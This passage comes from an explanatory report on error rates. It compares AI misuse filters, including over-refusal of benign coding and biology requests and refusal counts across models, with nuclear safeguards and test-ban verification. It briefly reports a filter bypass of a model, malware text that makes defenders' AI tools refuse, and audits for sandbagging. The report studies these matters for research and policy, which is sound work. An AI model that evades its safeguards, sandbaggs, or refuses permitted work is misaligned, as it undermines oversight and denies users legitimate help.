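The tolerable number of false refusals depends on what the filter guards against. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a service handles a billion harmless exchanges a year and each false refusal costs the user $10 in lost time. A 0.05% false-positive rate then costs users $5 million a year, and a 0.38% rate costs them $38 million. If the filter guards against an attack that would do $100 billion of damage, it breaks even by reducing the yearly probability of the attack by 0.005 percentage points at the lower rate, or 0.038 at the higher one. If it instead guards against scams that cost victims $1,000 each, it has to prevent 5,000 scams a year at the lower rate, or 38,000 at the higher one.

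The same reasoning can justify a very broad filter for biological weapons. If 1% of exchanges were about biology and the filter blocked them all, users would lose $100 million a year. The block would be worthwhile if it cut the yearly probability of a $100 billion attack by 0.1 percentage points. Anthropic defended its original block on similar grounds. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give a weapons developer significant help unavailable elsewhere, and it cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes.

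Hacking is harder to deal with, because blocking a request can also leave a defender without help. Anthropic divides these requests into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Fable 5's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Blocks all |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, writing code that exploits a flaw | Blocks, until Anthropic has better ways to check who is asking |
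| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other available models can already find | Allows many, but blocks a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, responding to a break-in | Should allow all |

The company calls its precautionary blocking in the third group a "safety margin". This blocking also catches some benign requests, and the company made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* against banning whole topics, because such bans hinder defenders and break down when attackers disguise their requests or split them up. They would instead weigh what a request adds to an attack against its value for defence, and consider how often legitimate users ask for the same thing.

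One reported miss by a misuse filter had consequences far greater than the help the model gave. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to find security flaws despite its filter. The US government learned of this and imposed export controls on the model three days after its release. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone until July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws. A new classifier now blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests.

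### What the filter does after a flag

Developers can tolerate more false positives if users still get a useful answer when a request is flagged. When a filter flags a request to Fable 5, a less capable model can answer instead. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that this model was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch. Anthropic later switched to Opus 5 for biology and chemistry but kept Opus 4.8 for hacking. If a weaker answer costs the user $1 and a refusal would cost $10, the developer can accept ten times as many false positives for the same total cost.

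The fallback to the weaker model was automatic in Anthropic's own apps, but software connecting directly to Fable 5 got a refusal unless its developer had turned the fallback on, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A false positive that is a minor inconvenience for one customer could therefore stop another's program. Users may also not know what caused a false positive, since Anthropic says its checks cover files and search results as well as what the user types.

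Human review lets the user keep the answer, but it doesn't scale well. At 100 million exchanges a day, a 0.05% flag rate would give reviewers 50,000 flags daily. At three minutes per flag, that is full-time work for over 300 people. Review also comes too late to stop a dangerous answer, though it can lead to a ban or a report to the police.

Another option is to check who the user is. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a blog post from the technology company WWT, describes two such schemes, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. Both let approved defenders do work that the filters normally block, such as analysing malware, but still block ransomware and similar requests for everyone. Anthropic has a comparable programme for life scientists and is working with the US government on another that will give them access to its most capable models.

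Vetting reduces false positives by lowering the base rate of harmful exchanges. If it cuts that rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million, the best threshold for approved users in the worked example has a false-positive rate of 0.007% instead of 1.2%. But the miss rate rises from 23% to 79%, so an impostor who passed the vetting would be much less likely to be caught. The higher miss rate is acceptable only if the vetting works and the most harmful requests stay under a stricter filter.

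### Are the filters too strict or too lax?

Critics of strict filters argue that they mainly hinder people who follow the rules, since attackers can use open-weight models that have no filter. WWT adds that some attackers now put text in their malware that makes defenders' AI tools refuse to analyse it, so a filter's false positives can directly help an attacker. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* describes limits on hacking that hinder legitimate defenders. Filters also hinder safety researchers. Hollinsworth and colleagues had to leave some commercial monitors out of their tests because the providers' filters blocked too many requests.

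The August update to Fable 5 also supports this view. If Anthropic could remove 85% of the model's biology blocks within two months, many of them probably did little for safety. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally blocks harmful requests, but gives no miss rate for either version, so outsiders can't tell whether the new one misses more.

The evidence that filters are too lax comes from both the jailbreaks and the large differences between models. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests whose stated aim was to make something more harmful, and sent each one to every model five times.

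| Developer | Model | Refusals out of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Each of four Claude models | 75 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 75 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Mini | 8 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 34 |
| Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek | One model each | 1 |

OpenAI's and Google's smaller models refused far less often than their larger ones. That may be reasonable if the smaller models know too little to help an attacker much, but the test did not measure how useful their answers would be. If those answers are useful, a strict filter on a larger model mostly sends attackers to the smaller ones.

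A cap on refusals may also be too low for the harm at stake. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a 0.1% cap on false positives is the best choice for the example detector only if a miss is about 850 times as bad as a false refusal. Helping someone build a biological weapon is surely much worse than that, so the filter should refuse more. But if only one exchange in a billion would give a weapons developer real help, the same cap implies that a miss is about 8.5 million times as bad, which is much easier to defend. AI companies could narrow the range of plausible base rates by publishing how many of their flags are correct and what they find when they read a random sample of the exchanges their filters let through. For harms as rare as one in a billion, though, even a very large sample would probably contain no cases.

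## What detection and false-alarm rates do nuclear inspectors aim for?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, plans its measurements to have a 90–95% chance of detecting the loss of roughly a bomb's worth of material, with less than a 5% chance of a false alarm. This is the most developed example of treaty inspectors choosing both rates in advance.

### Four numbers

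Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the IAEA checks that they don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses. The standard inspection agreement's aim is "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities", but it gives no numbers for either term. An advisory group of technical experts supplied them in 1977, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005). The table's definitions and values come from an IAEA booklet (1985), except for two uranium values from Cochran.

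| Quantity | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Significant quantity | The approximate amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive | 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, 20 tonnes of thorium |
| Detection time | The longest acceptable delay between a diversion and its detection | About as long as it takes to turn the material into bomb parts, from 7–10 days for plutonium metal to a year for natural uranium |
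| Detection probability | The chance of detecting a diversion that has happened | 90–95% |
| False-alarm probability | The chance of an alarm when nothing has been diverted | Below 5% |

The IAEA attributes these values to "technico-political judgement and consensus", since physics alone can't determine them. They are guidelines for planning, so a site that falls short of them does not breach the treaty. The agency also sets a goal for each site that accounts for how accurately the material there can be measured.

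The timing goals for inspections changed little between 1985 and 2005. In 1985 the IAEA aimed to detect a diversion within four weeks for fresh plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and within a year for low-enriched or natural uranium. The 2005 goals were practically the same, at one month and one year, with three months for plutonium and highly enriched uranium in used fuel. By then, the agency could set longer goals for states where it had concluded that there was no undeclared nuclear material.

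Cochran, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, thinks some of the numbers are too lax. He would cut the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth of their current values. He also points out that the one-month goal is longer than the 7–10 days in which a prepared state could make bomb parts from metal. He considers that estimate realistic because he reckons Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less.

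### How a material balance test works

To find out whether material is missing, a site adds up what it should have and compares the total with what it measures. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

With perfect measurements and no losses, the MUF would be zero. Real measurements have errors, and a statistical manual from the IAEA (1982) traces them to weighing the material, taking samples and analysing the samples. Some errors are random. Others are systematic, such as those from a badly calibrated scale, and affect many measurements in the same way. Statisticians combine them into a standard deviation for the MUF, σ, and the alarm sounds when

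MUF > k × σ

with k usually between 2 and 3. If the errors follow a normal distribution and nothing is missing, the false-alarm rate depends only on k. If someone has taken an amount M, the average MUF rises from zero to M, and the test detects the loss with the probability that a standard normal variable is below M/σ − k.

The last column of the table assumes that someone has taken 8 kg of plutonium and that σ is 2.4 kg. The top row has a k of 1.64, which gives the IAEA's 5% limit.

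| k | False alarms per test | At least one false alarm in 12 monthly tests | At least one in 52 weekly tests | Chance of detecting the loss in one test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 46% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 24% | 70% | 91% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 7% | 28% | 80% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 1.6% | 7% | 63% |

With monthly tests at a 5% false-alarm rate, a compliant site would have almost an even chance of at least one false alarm each year. Raising the threshold k to 3 nearly eliminates false alarms, but the test then misses more than a third of diversions. To get back to 90% detection at that threshold, the site would have to reduce its measurement error σ to about 1.9 kg.

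The yearly figures assume that the tests are independent, which is only roughly true. One month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock, so overestimating that stock makes the first month's balance too low and the second month's too high. A systematic error can also push every balance in the same direction.

An alarm starts an investigation. The IAEA calls such findings anomalies and says they generally have innocent causes, such as a recording error. Investigating them brings the final false-alarm probability "far below" 5%, though the booklet gives no figure. With monthly tests and a k of 2, clearing nine out of ten false alarms would cut the chance of an unresolved false alarm within a year from 24% to about 3%. But if investigators also wrongly dismissed one in ten alarms caused by real diversions, detection would fall from 91% to 82%.

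### How far have inspectors met the goals?

The IAEA reported in 1985 that it met its inspection goals at many sites of various types. Those goals are easiest to meet where material comes in separate items, such as fuel assemblies, because inspectors can count them. Powders and liquids have to be measured, and the measurement errors grow with the amount a plant processes.

The hardest case is a large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Cochran estimates that the unexplained difference at such plants is 0.5–1% of the plutonium they process. A plant that processes 800 tonnes of fuel a year, about 1% of it plutonium, handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, so the difference is 40–80 kg, or five to ten significant quantities. He concludes that a state with a large plant could divert 8 kg in about a month without detection.

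The balance test shows why. If σ for the year were 40 kg, a test with a k of 2 would detect the loss of 8 kg only 3.6% of the time, slightly more often than it would raise a false alarm. Monthly balances would make a quick theft easier to detect. If σ shrank in proportion to the amount processed, to 3.3 kg a month, the test would detect the loss of 8 kg in a single month about 66% of the time. But a state that spread the theft evenly over the year would have only a 36% chance of setting off at least one alarm, compared with 24% for a state that took nothing.

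Cochran reports that limited resources and resistance from member countries kept the IAEA from inspecting as often as its goals required.

The goals also do not cover secret sites. In 1985 the agency had no authority to search for undeclared nuclear activity, so the 90–95% was the chance of detecting a diversion from a declared site. A state could avoid these inspections by building a hidden plant. Cochran quotes an estimate that a plant producing 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year might occupy only 500 square metres and use less than 100 kilowatts. Since 1995, inspectors have been much better at detecting illicit enrichment inside declared plants, because they can analyse particles from surfaces there.

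### How much detection does deterrence need?

Inspectors can deter violations without catching every one. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) illustrates this with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. If a ticket costs €3 and the fine is €60 (invented figures), fare-dodging costs more on average than buying a ticket once inspectors check slightly more than 5% of passengers.

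For a treaty, let G be what a state gains from a violation that inspectors miss, and L what it loses if it is accused. Let p be the detection probability and a the probability of a false accusation. A state that violates the treaty can expect (1 − p) × G − p × L. A state that complies can expect −a × L, because inspectors may accuse it anyway. Compliance therefore pays when

(p − a) × L > (1 − p) × G

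Solving for p gives the lowest detection probability that deters:

p > (G + a × L) / (G + L)

| Gain and loss | No false accusations | a = 5% | a = 20% | a = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss is 4 times the gain | 20% | 24% | 36% | 60% |
| Loss equals gain | 50% | 53% | 60% | 75% |
| Gain is 4 times the loss | 80% | 81% | 84% | 90% |

If a state would lose four times as much from an accusation as it hopes to gain from a violation, even a test that misses three-quarters of violations is enough to deter it, provided that false accusations are rare. False accusations weaken deterrence because a state then risks punishment even if it complies. Suppose the loss is twice the gain and inspectors detect half of all violations. That is enough to deter violations if inspectors never accuse compliant states, but not if they accuse 30% of them. If they accused compliant states as often as violators,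 the inspections would give states no reason to comply.

The treaty inspector in the earlier worked example misses half of all violations and wrongly accuses 0.13% of compliant states. By this formula, those error rates would deter any state that would lose even slightly more from an accusation than it would gain from an undetected violation. To deter a state that would gain ten times as much as it would lose, the inspector would have to set the detector's threshold so that it wrongly accuses about 5% of compliant states.

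The IAEA's goals would deter states that are much more tempted to cheat. With 90% detection and 5% false accusations, cheating is worthwhile only if the gain is more than 8.5 times the loss. With 95% detection, the gain has to be more than 18 times the loss. These limits depend on what other governments do after an accusation. If a state expects them to respond only half the time, its expected loss is halved, and so are both limits.

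Avenhaus assumes that a false alarm costs a state less than being caught in a real violation, for instance because it can clear its name. If the cost of a false alarm is F, the condition becomes

p × L − a × F > (1 − p) × G

An investigation that clears innocent states quickly therefore strengthens deterrence, even if it doesn't make the original test any more accurate.

### Why should inspectors commit themselves in advance?

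So far the state has taken the inspector's behaviour as given. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats the inspector and the inspected party as players who each respond to the other. This extends ordinary statistical testing, where nobody changes what they do because of the test. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) similarly distinguishes treaty inspectors, who face an opponent, from factories that check their products for random faults.

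The inspector's incentives can undermine deterrence. If a state is certain to comply, an inspection can only produce a false alarm, which harms both sides, so the inspector prefers not to inspect. But a state that expects no inspection has an incentive to cheat. In Avenhaus's model, neither certain compliance nor certain cheating is stable, so the state cheats some of the time. For example, suppose that detecting a violation instead of missing it benefits the inspector ten times as much as a false alarm harms it. If inspections detect 90% of violations and raise false alarms in 5% of cases where the state complies, the state would cheat about once in 181 occasions.

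The inspector can avoid this by announcing a test and its false-alarm rate beforehand and being bound to carry it out. The state then knows it will be inspected, and if the rates satisfy the condition above, it does best to comply. Avenhaus and colleagues call this leadership. It is a reason for a treaty to specify the frequency of inspections and the threshold they use, even if everyone expects the parties to comply.

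### A proposal for finding warheads in orbit

Huber's *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) applies the same approach to nuclear weapons in space. The 1967 treaty bans these weapons but doesn't provide for inspections. Huber simulates the inspection of 7,852 Starlink satellites, any of which could in principle hide a warhead. An inspecting satellite would fire a beam of high-energy photons at each of them. If a satellite held a warhead, the beam would split some of the warhead's uranium or plutonium atoms, and a detector would pick up the neutrons released.

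Other materials and cosmic rays also produce neutrons, so Huber uses a likelihood-ratio test set to detect 90% of warheads at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. At that rate, inspecting every satellite would produce about eight false alarms on average, and he allows for about ten. If the constellation held one warhead, only about a tenth of the alarms would be correct. Accusing the operator after every alarm would therefore almost certainly lead to a false accusation.

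Huber instead sends each flagged satellite to a second inspection for gamma rays, done from closer range or with a higher dose of radiation. In his simulation, a warhead keeps emitting gamma rays for about a thousandth of a second after a pulse of radiation, because fission in one atom sets off fission in others. Harmless depleted uranium practically stops emitting them within ten millionths of a second.

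Inspecting the whole constellation in five years would take 69 inspecting satellites of the simplest type. Inspecting a random tenth of it would take 17, and a state that had hidden five warheads would have a 37% chance of being discovered. Huber thinks that may be enough to deter a state from hiding them. By the formula above, it is enough if false accusations are negligible and the state's loss from discovery would be more than 1.7 times the gain it hoped for. With one hidden warhead, the chance of discovery is only about 9%, so the loss would have to be about ten times the gain.

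All of these rates come from a simulation, and nobody has yet built the required kind of laser for use in space. Huber also left out the South Atlantic Anomaly, a region where satellites encounter more radiation, so the real false-positive rate could be higher. The plan depends on cooperation too, because a satellite could move away from its inspector.

### What carries over to AI models?

States negotiating an AI treaty could copy much of the procedure by agreeing on both error rates beforehand, inspecting a random sample, and investigating every flag before accusing anyone. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored verification in 31 arms-control agreements from 0 to 100. They think an AI agreement could borrow reporting duties and event-triggered inspections from these agreements, but that deep access to systems and training data would be much harder to obtain.

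The researchers' scores average about 14 points higher for agreements on more dangerous weapons, but politics also mattered. START I, a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, scored 59, while the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no negotiated verification protocol, scored 19. The researchers chose the weighting used in these scores, so small differences mean little. Their point about access still matters a great deal for model inspection, because an inspector who can't run a model's weights can judge it only by its behaviour.

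Even with full access to an AI model, inspectors would have no agreed signal to measure. The United States and the Soviet Union banned the SS-20 missile but permitted the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, and inspectors could tell them apart by the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that nuclear verification works because independent experts can check such physical measurements against objective standards. They find no equivalent for AI, since methods for interpreting a model's internal workings don't yet give evidence that all experts would accept. This objection is stronger for models than for chips and data centres, which are physical objects that inspectors can count.

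Error rates are also harder to predict without a standard. Nuclear inspectors can measure reference samples of known composition, estimate σ and calculate the false-alarm rate for any k, but AI inspectors have no reference sample for a hidden goal. Cooney and colleagues found that a threshold based on ordinary chat was poorly suited to questions about hidden behaviour, so a rate measured on one model or task may not hold for another.

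Nobody has agreed on a significant quantity for AI either. For plutonium, the quantity is based roughly on how much a bomb requires. An AI treaty might set a limit on the computing power used in training, or on a model's score in a test of dangerous capabilities. Computing power is easier to measure, but developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less of it, so the limit would need regular revision. Fujimoto and Benz warn that the technology may have advanced by the time negotiators reach an agreement.

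A material balance would not work for the models themselves. If someone takes 8 kg of plutonium, the plant has 8 kg less, but copying a model leaves the original in place. Inspectors would also have less time to detect a theft, because a copied model needs no conversion before someone can use it.

The deterrence formula still applies, and its results for the audits described earlier are discouraging. If a treaty inspection did only as well as the auditors in the last phase of the sandbagging game, the detection rate p would be 50% and the false-alarm rate a would be 67%. A state would then be more likely to be accused if it complied than if it cheated. The best agent probe's rates, 73% detection with 1% false positives, would deter a state whose gain was less than about 2.7 times its loss, but nobody has shown that a test of a state's declaration could do as well.

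## What have false accusations under test-ban treaties cost?

In the worked example, a false accusation against a state counts as much as ten misses, but that ratio was invented. Two disputes over nuclear testing give some idea of what false accusations do in practice. In both, seismic measurements led US officials to suspect Moscow of breaking a treaty, and later evidence contradicted them. Neither dispute led to armed conflict, and most of the harm was to the treaties.

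### How rock made Soviet tests look too large

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests by the United States and the Soviet Union to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries began observing it in 1976, although neither had ratified it. Seismometers around the world easily detect explosions that large, so the dispute was about how large the Soviet tests were.

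Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain how US analysts estimated the yield. They measured the P wave, a compression wave that usually reaches a station first, and took the logarithm of its amplitude divided by its period, with a correction for distance. The average over many stations was the magnitude, M. They then found the yield in kilotons, q, from the formula

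M = A + B × log q + bias correction

The constants A and B came from US explosions in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The rock under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, is old and cold and transmits the wave strongly. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore has a higher magnitude than an identical one in Nevada, and without a bias correction the formula overestimates its yield. The United States had seen this effect in 1965, when it exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

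Seismologists can estimate the bias from waves that travel along the earth's surface and mostly avoid the hot rock. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report for the US Congress, puts the bias at 0.3 to 0.4 units of magnitude. Suppose the right correction is 0.35 and magnitude rises by 0.8 (an illustrative figure, since the official one was secret) for each tenfold increase in yield. A legal test of 150 kilotons would then look like about 410 kilotons without correction, and about 250 with half the correction.

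In 1976 the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above the treaty limit. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the claim. The next year, the Air Force's scientific panel agreed that the formula for estimating the size of Soviet tests needed a correction. It recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test, and the United States used roughly that amount. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

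The panel in effect treated a miss as worse than a false positive. That may have been reasonable, but the panel should have accounted for it when setting the threshold for an accusation. Instead, it built that preference into the measurement, which made its own caution look like evidence of cheating. AI inspectors would risk a similar bias if they calibrated a detector on one country's models and used it on another's.

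### Legal tests that read as illegal

Even with the right correction, some legal tests near the limit will appear to exceed it. US officials gave the uncertainty of their method as a "factor of 2", meaning that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Half of the estimates would exceed 150 kilotons. If only half of the bias correction were applied, about 92% would exceed 150 kilotons, using the illustrative figures above.

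The Office of Technology Assessment found that, depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have best estimates above the treaty's 150-kiloton limit. When it applied the same method to American tests, about as many came out above the limit. The Soviet estimates were all within the scatter expected if no test had exceeded the limit. The treaty's supporting documents also allowed for one or two slight, accidental breaches a year.

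To avoid false accusations, an inspector could ignore any reading that a legal test might easily produce. The table assumes that the inspector accuses a state only if a test of exactly 150 kilotons would give a reading that high at most 2.5% of the time. It also assumes that the bias correction is right and the random errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale.

| Uncertainty | Accuse above | Chance of catching one 200-kiloton test | Chance of catching one 300-kiloton test |
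|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 300 kilotons | 13% | 50% |
| Factor of 1.5 | 225 kilotons | 28% | 92% |
| Factor of 1.3 | 195 kilotons | 57% | 99.9% |

The Office of Technology Assessment thought analysts could bring the uncertainty in yield estimates close to a factor of 1.5 by combining P waves with other seismic waves, and to 1.3 by also calibrating the Soviet site with explosions of known yield. Calibration matters most for correcting bias, because a systematic error does not average out over many tests.

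A country could not rely on errors in yield estimates to hide cheating, though some officials made it sound as if it could. A Defense Department witness told the Senate in 1987 that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have a yield as high as 300. But a 300-kiloton test had only about one chance in 40 of being estimated at 150 or less, and three such tests had about one chance in 64,000 of all being estimated that low. Each was just as likely to be estimated at 600 or more.

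### Did the correction excuse cheating?

*The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, argues that the Carter White House ordered the correction to avoid confronting Moscow. In this account, the correction halved the estimated yields, but within a year Soviet tests nearly doubled in size and again appeared to be far above the limit. Most of these tests took place in the same part of Kazakhstan, so differences in rock could not explain the increase. If the later tests were legal, the earlier ones must have been below 75 kilotons, half the limit. The Heritage Foundation found it incredible that the Soviet Union had kept its tests that small for almost three years, especially as it was introducing missiles with much larger warheads.

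The comparison between tests is sound, because a bias that affects them all equally cancels out, but it shows only that yields rose. Concluding that they rose past 150 kilotons requires assuming that the earlier tests were already close to the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment offers other explanations. Yields in Kazakhstan had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic island. Moscow had also agreed to let Americans measure explosions in Kazakhstan, which would have helped expose any past violations.

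Direct yield estimates also pointed to compliance. The Columbia University seismologist Sykes and his colleagues used a correction of 0.35 and estimated the six largest Kazakh tests of 1976–86 at 140 to 176 kilotons, averaging about 153. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, likewise blame the claims of cheating on a failure to allow properly for geology.

The critics of the accusation were not all independent of each other. Van der Vink directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, Sykes was on its advisory panel, and Paine worked for an environmental group that helped set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union. The strongest support for their view therefore comes from Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, whose statistical studies also found the Soviet tests consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. Even the Heritage Foundation, which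 thought Soviet compliance extremely unlikely, accepted that it was "technically plausible".

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its explosions on site. The Reagan administration wanted to use a method called CORRTEX, in which the shock wave crushes a cable buried near the bomb, and how fast the cable is crushed indicates the yield. According to press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine, CORRTEX put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent violation by the United States. US officials insisted that the yield was below the limit, and Soviet scientists, using distant seismometers, put it at 140 kilotons. CORRTEX had a stated uncertainty of about 30%, so its reading was consistent with both claims.

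The US softened its accusation slowly. In June 1988 the head of the US arms control agency still spoke of a "likely violation". The Bush administration's first report on the subject, in February 1990, said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate approved the treaty that September.

### An earthquake in the Kara Sea

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, so its inspectors have to decide whether even a small tremor was an explosion. On 16 August 1997, seismometers recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, where Russia still had a nuclear test site. Smith (1997) reconstructs what happened next in *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*, a Washington Post article.

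The CIA already had reasons to be suspicious. Russia's atomic energy minister had recently visited the site, and satellite photographs showed equipment going into the ground, with cables leading to nearby buildings. One analyst called the activity "a dead ringer" for preparations for past tests. The tremor also came close to 5 a.m. local time, and past Russian tests had also taken place close to the hour. Some of the seismic signals resembled those of earlier explosions.

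The event's location was evidence against a nuclear test. Within about an hour, computers at the treaty's prototype data centre in Virginia had placed it under the Kara Sea, more than 60 miles from the island. The CIA convened about ten specialists, who rejected the data from Russia and Sweden because the sensors were not properly calibrated. They concluded that the event had probably happened at sea but could have been at the test site. The alert that reached policymakers left out this doubt and placed the event at the test site. It gave the coordinates of an earlier Russian nuclear test, an error that intelligence officials could not explain.

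| Date in 1997 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 August | The data centre locates the tremor at sea |
| 18 August | The CIA tells policymakers that Russia has probably conducted a nuclear test |
| 21 August | Norwegian scientists tell the Pentagon that the event was offshore |
| 28 August | The Washington Times reports the suspicion |
| Early September | The CIA's committee accepts that the event was at sea and unconnected with the test site |
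| 17 October | A White House official still calls it "more likely than not explosive" |
| 4 November | The CIA announces that it was almost certainly not nuclear |

The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador, and the senior US diplomat in Moscow delivered a similar protest. A spokesman for Russia's atomic energy ministry told Bellona (1997), an environmental group, that the event was natural and that the work at the site did not violate the treaty.

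The evidence for an earthquake grew as seismologists collected data from more stations. In *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, Richards and Kim (1997) compared a Finnish station's recordings of the event and of a past explosion at the test site. S waves travel more slowly than P waves, so the gap between their arrivals grows with distance. The gap was about eight seconds longer for the event, so it happened farther from the station than the explosion did. Its P wave was also weak compared with its S wave, as is typical of earthquakes. The sea where it happened is about 400 metres deep, and a secret test there would have required a vast drilling operation. A smaller tremor came from the same area four hours later.

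Experts disagreed about what the waves showed. *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* (1997), a study from Los Alamos, another US weapons laboratory, found that the ratio of P to S waves clearly matched that of earthquakes. *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (1997), by the Norwegian seismologists at NORSAR who had contacted the Pentagon, found the ratio inconclusive. It described an earthquake as likely because of the location, but reached no firm conclusion about the cause. Both studies placed the event under the sea, about 100 kilometres or more from the test site, which was enough to rule out an explosion there.

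The CIA's director asked a panel of four experts to review the case. They concluded, according to the CIA's *REVIEW OF ACTIVITY AND EVENTS RELATED TO RUSSIAN NUCLEAR TEST SITE* (1997), that the event was "almost certainly" unconnected with the site and was not nuclear. The panel would not say whether it was an earthquake or some other kind of explosion, but one member, the seismologist Eugene Herrin, had told Smith in October, "It's an earthquake."

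The panel agreed with the CIA that Russia had carried out weapons-related experiments at the site in mid-August. Russia said they involved no nuclear fission, and the treaty permits such experiments. The United States conducted similar ones in Nevada that year. Preparations for these experiments can look much like preparations for a nuclear test, so the satellite photographs were weaker evidence than they seemed. That September, an earthquake struck the Nevada test site while Americans were preparing an experiment there.

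Earlier earthquakes had raised similar alarms. Sykes (1997), in *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating*, counts five small earthquakes on or near Novaya Zemlya since 1986 and reports that Pentagon officials initially described four of them as suspicious or ambiguous. That would be a false-positive rate of 80%, although five cases are too few for a reliable estimate. Such a rate matters less when a flag leads only to more analysis, but in August 1997 diplomats protested before the analysis was finished.

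### What the accusations cost

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty was not ratified until 14 years after it took effect, but the accusations were only part of the reason. President Carter withdrew it from the Senate because he preferred to negotiate a complete ban. Van der Vink and Paine argue that his successors used doubts about verification to avoid further limits on testing. If so, better measurements alone might not have shortened the delay by much. But the Office of Technology Assessment reports that worries about measuring Soviet tests were at least part of the reason the Senate had not approved the treaty.

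The delay also made those worries harder to resolve. Yields from past tests would have helped to calibrate the formula, but the treaty required the two countries to exchange them only after ratification, and they did not do so until 1988. On-site measurements were a reasonable answer to the Heritage Foundation's objection that Moscow could supply false yields. The dispute led both countries to accept these measurements, which could serve as a useful precedent for later treaties.

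The Kara Sea alarm did little direct harm. It led to two formal protests, some public suspicion of Russia, and weeks of work by scientists and officials. It may have done more damage to confidence in verification. President Clinton sent the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty to the Senate in September 1997, while US officials were still calling the event unresolved. Some opponents took the confusion as proof that nobody could verify the treaty. Richards and Kim concluded the opposite, because the monitoring system had located a very small earthquake within about an hour. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Verification was one of the main objections, but nobody can say whether the false alarm changed any votes.

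Sykes also warned that a government that makes too many false accusations will not be believed when it detects a real violation. In both disputes, Moscow suffered little beyond protests and public suspicion. That limited the harm from a false accusation, but it also suggests that a state caught in a real violation might not have lost much more. According to the deterrence formula, consequences this weak do little to discourage cheating.

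### A miss and a false finding in Iraq

Iraq shows that both errors can have much more serious consequences. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites in the 1980s. During those years Iraq was secretly developing several methods of enriching uranium, partly at a research centre the inspectors visited. They discovered the scale of the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA's numerical goals did not help, because they covered only declared sites. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait and lost the war, the programme might have stayed hidden until it produced a bomb.

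A false finding contributed to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The US and British governments claimed that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. A US-led coalition invaded in March, and the war and the violence that followed killed more than 100,000 people. Investigators later found no stockpiles of these weapons and no active nuclear programme. Analysts had earlier missed a large secret Iraqi programme, which probably contributed to the error by giving them reason to distrust signs that Iraq was complying.

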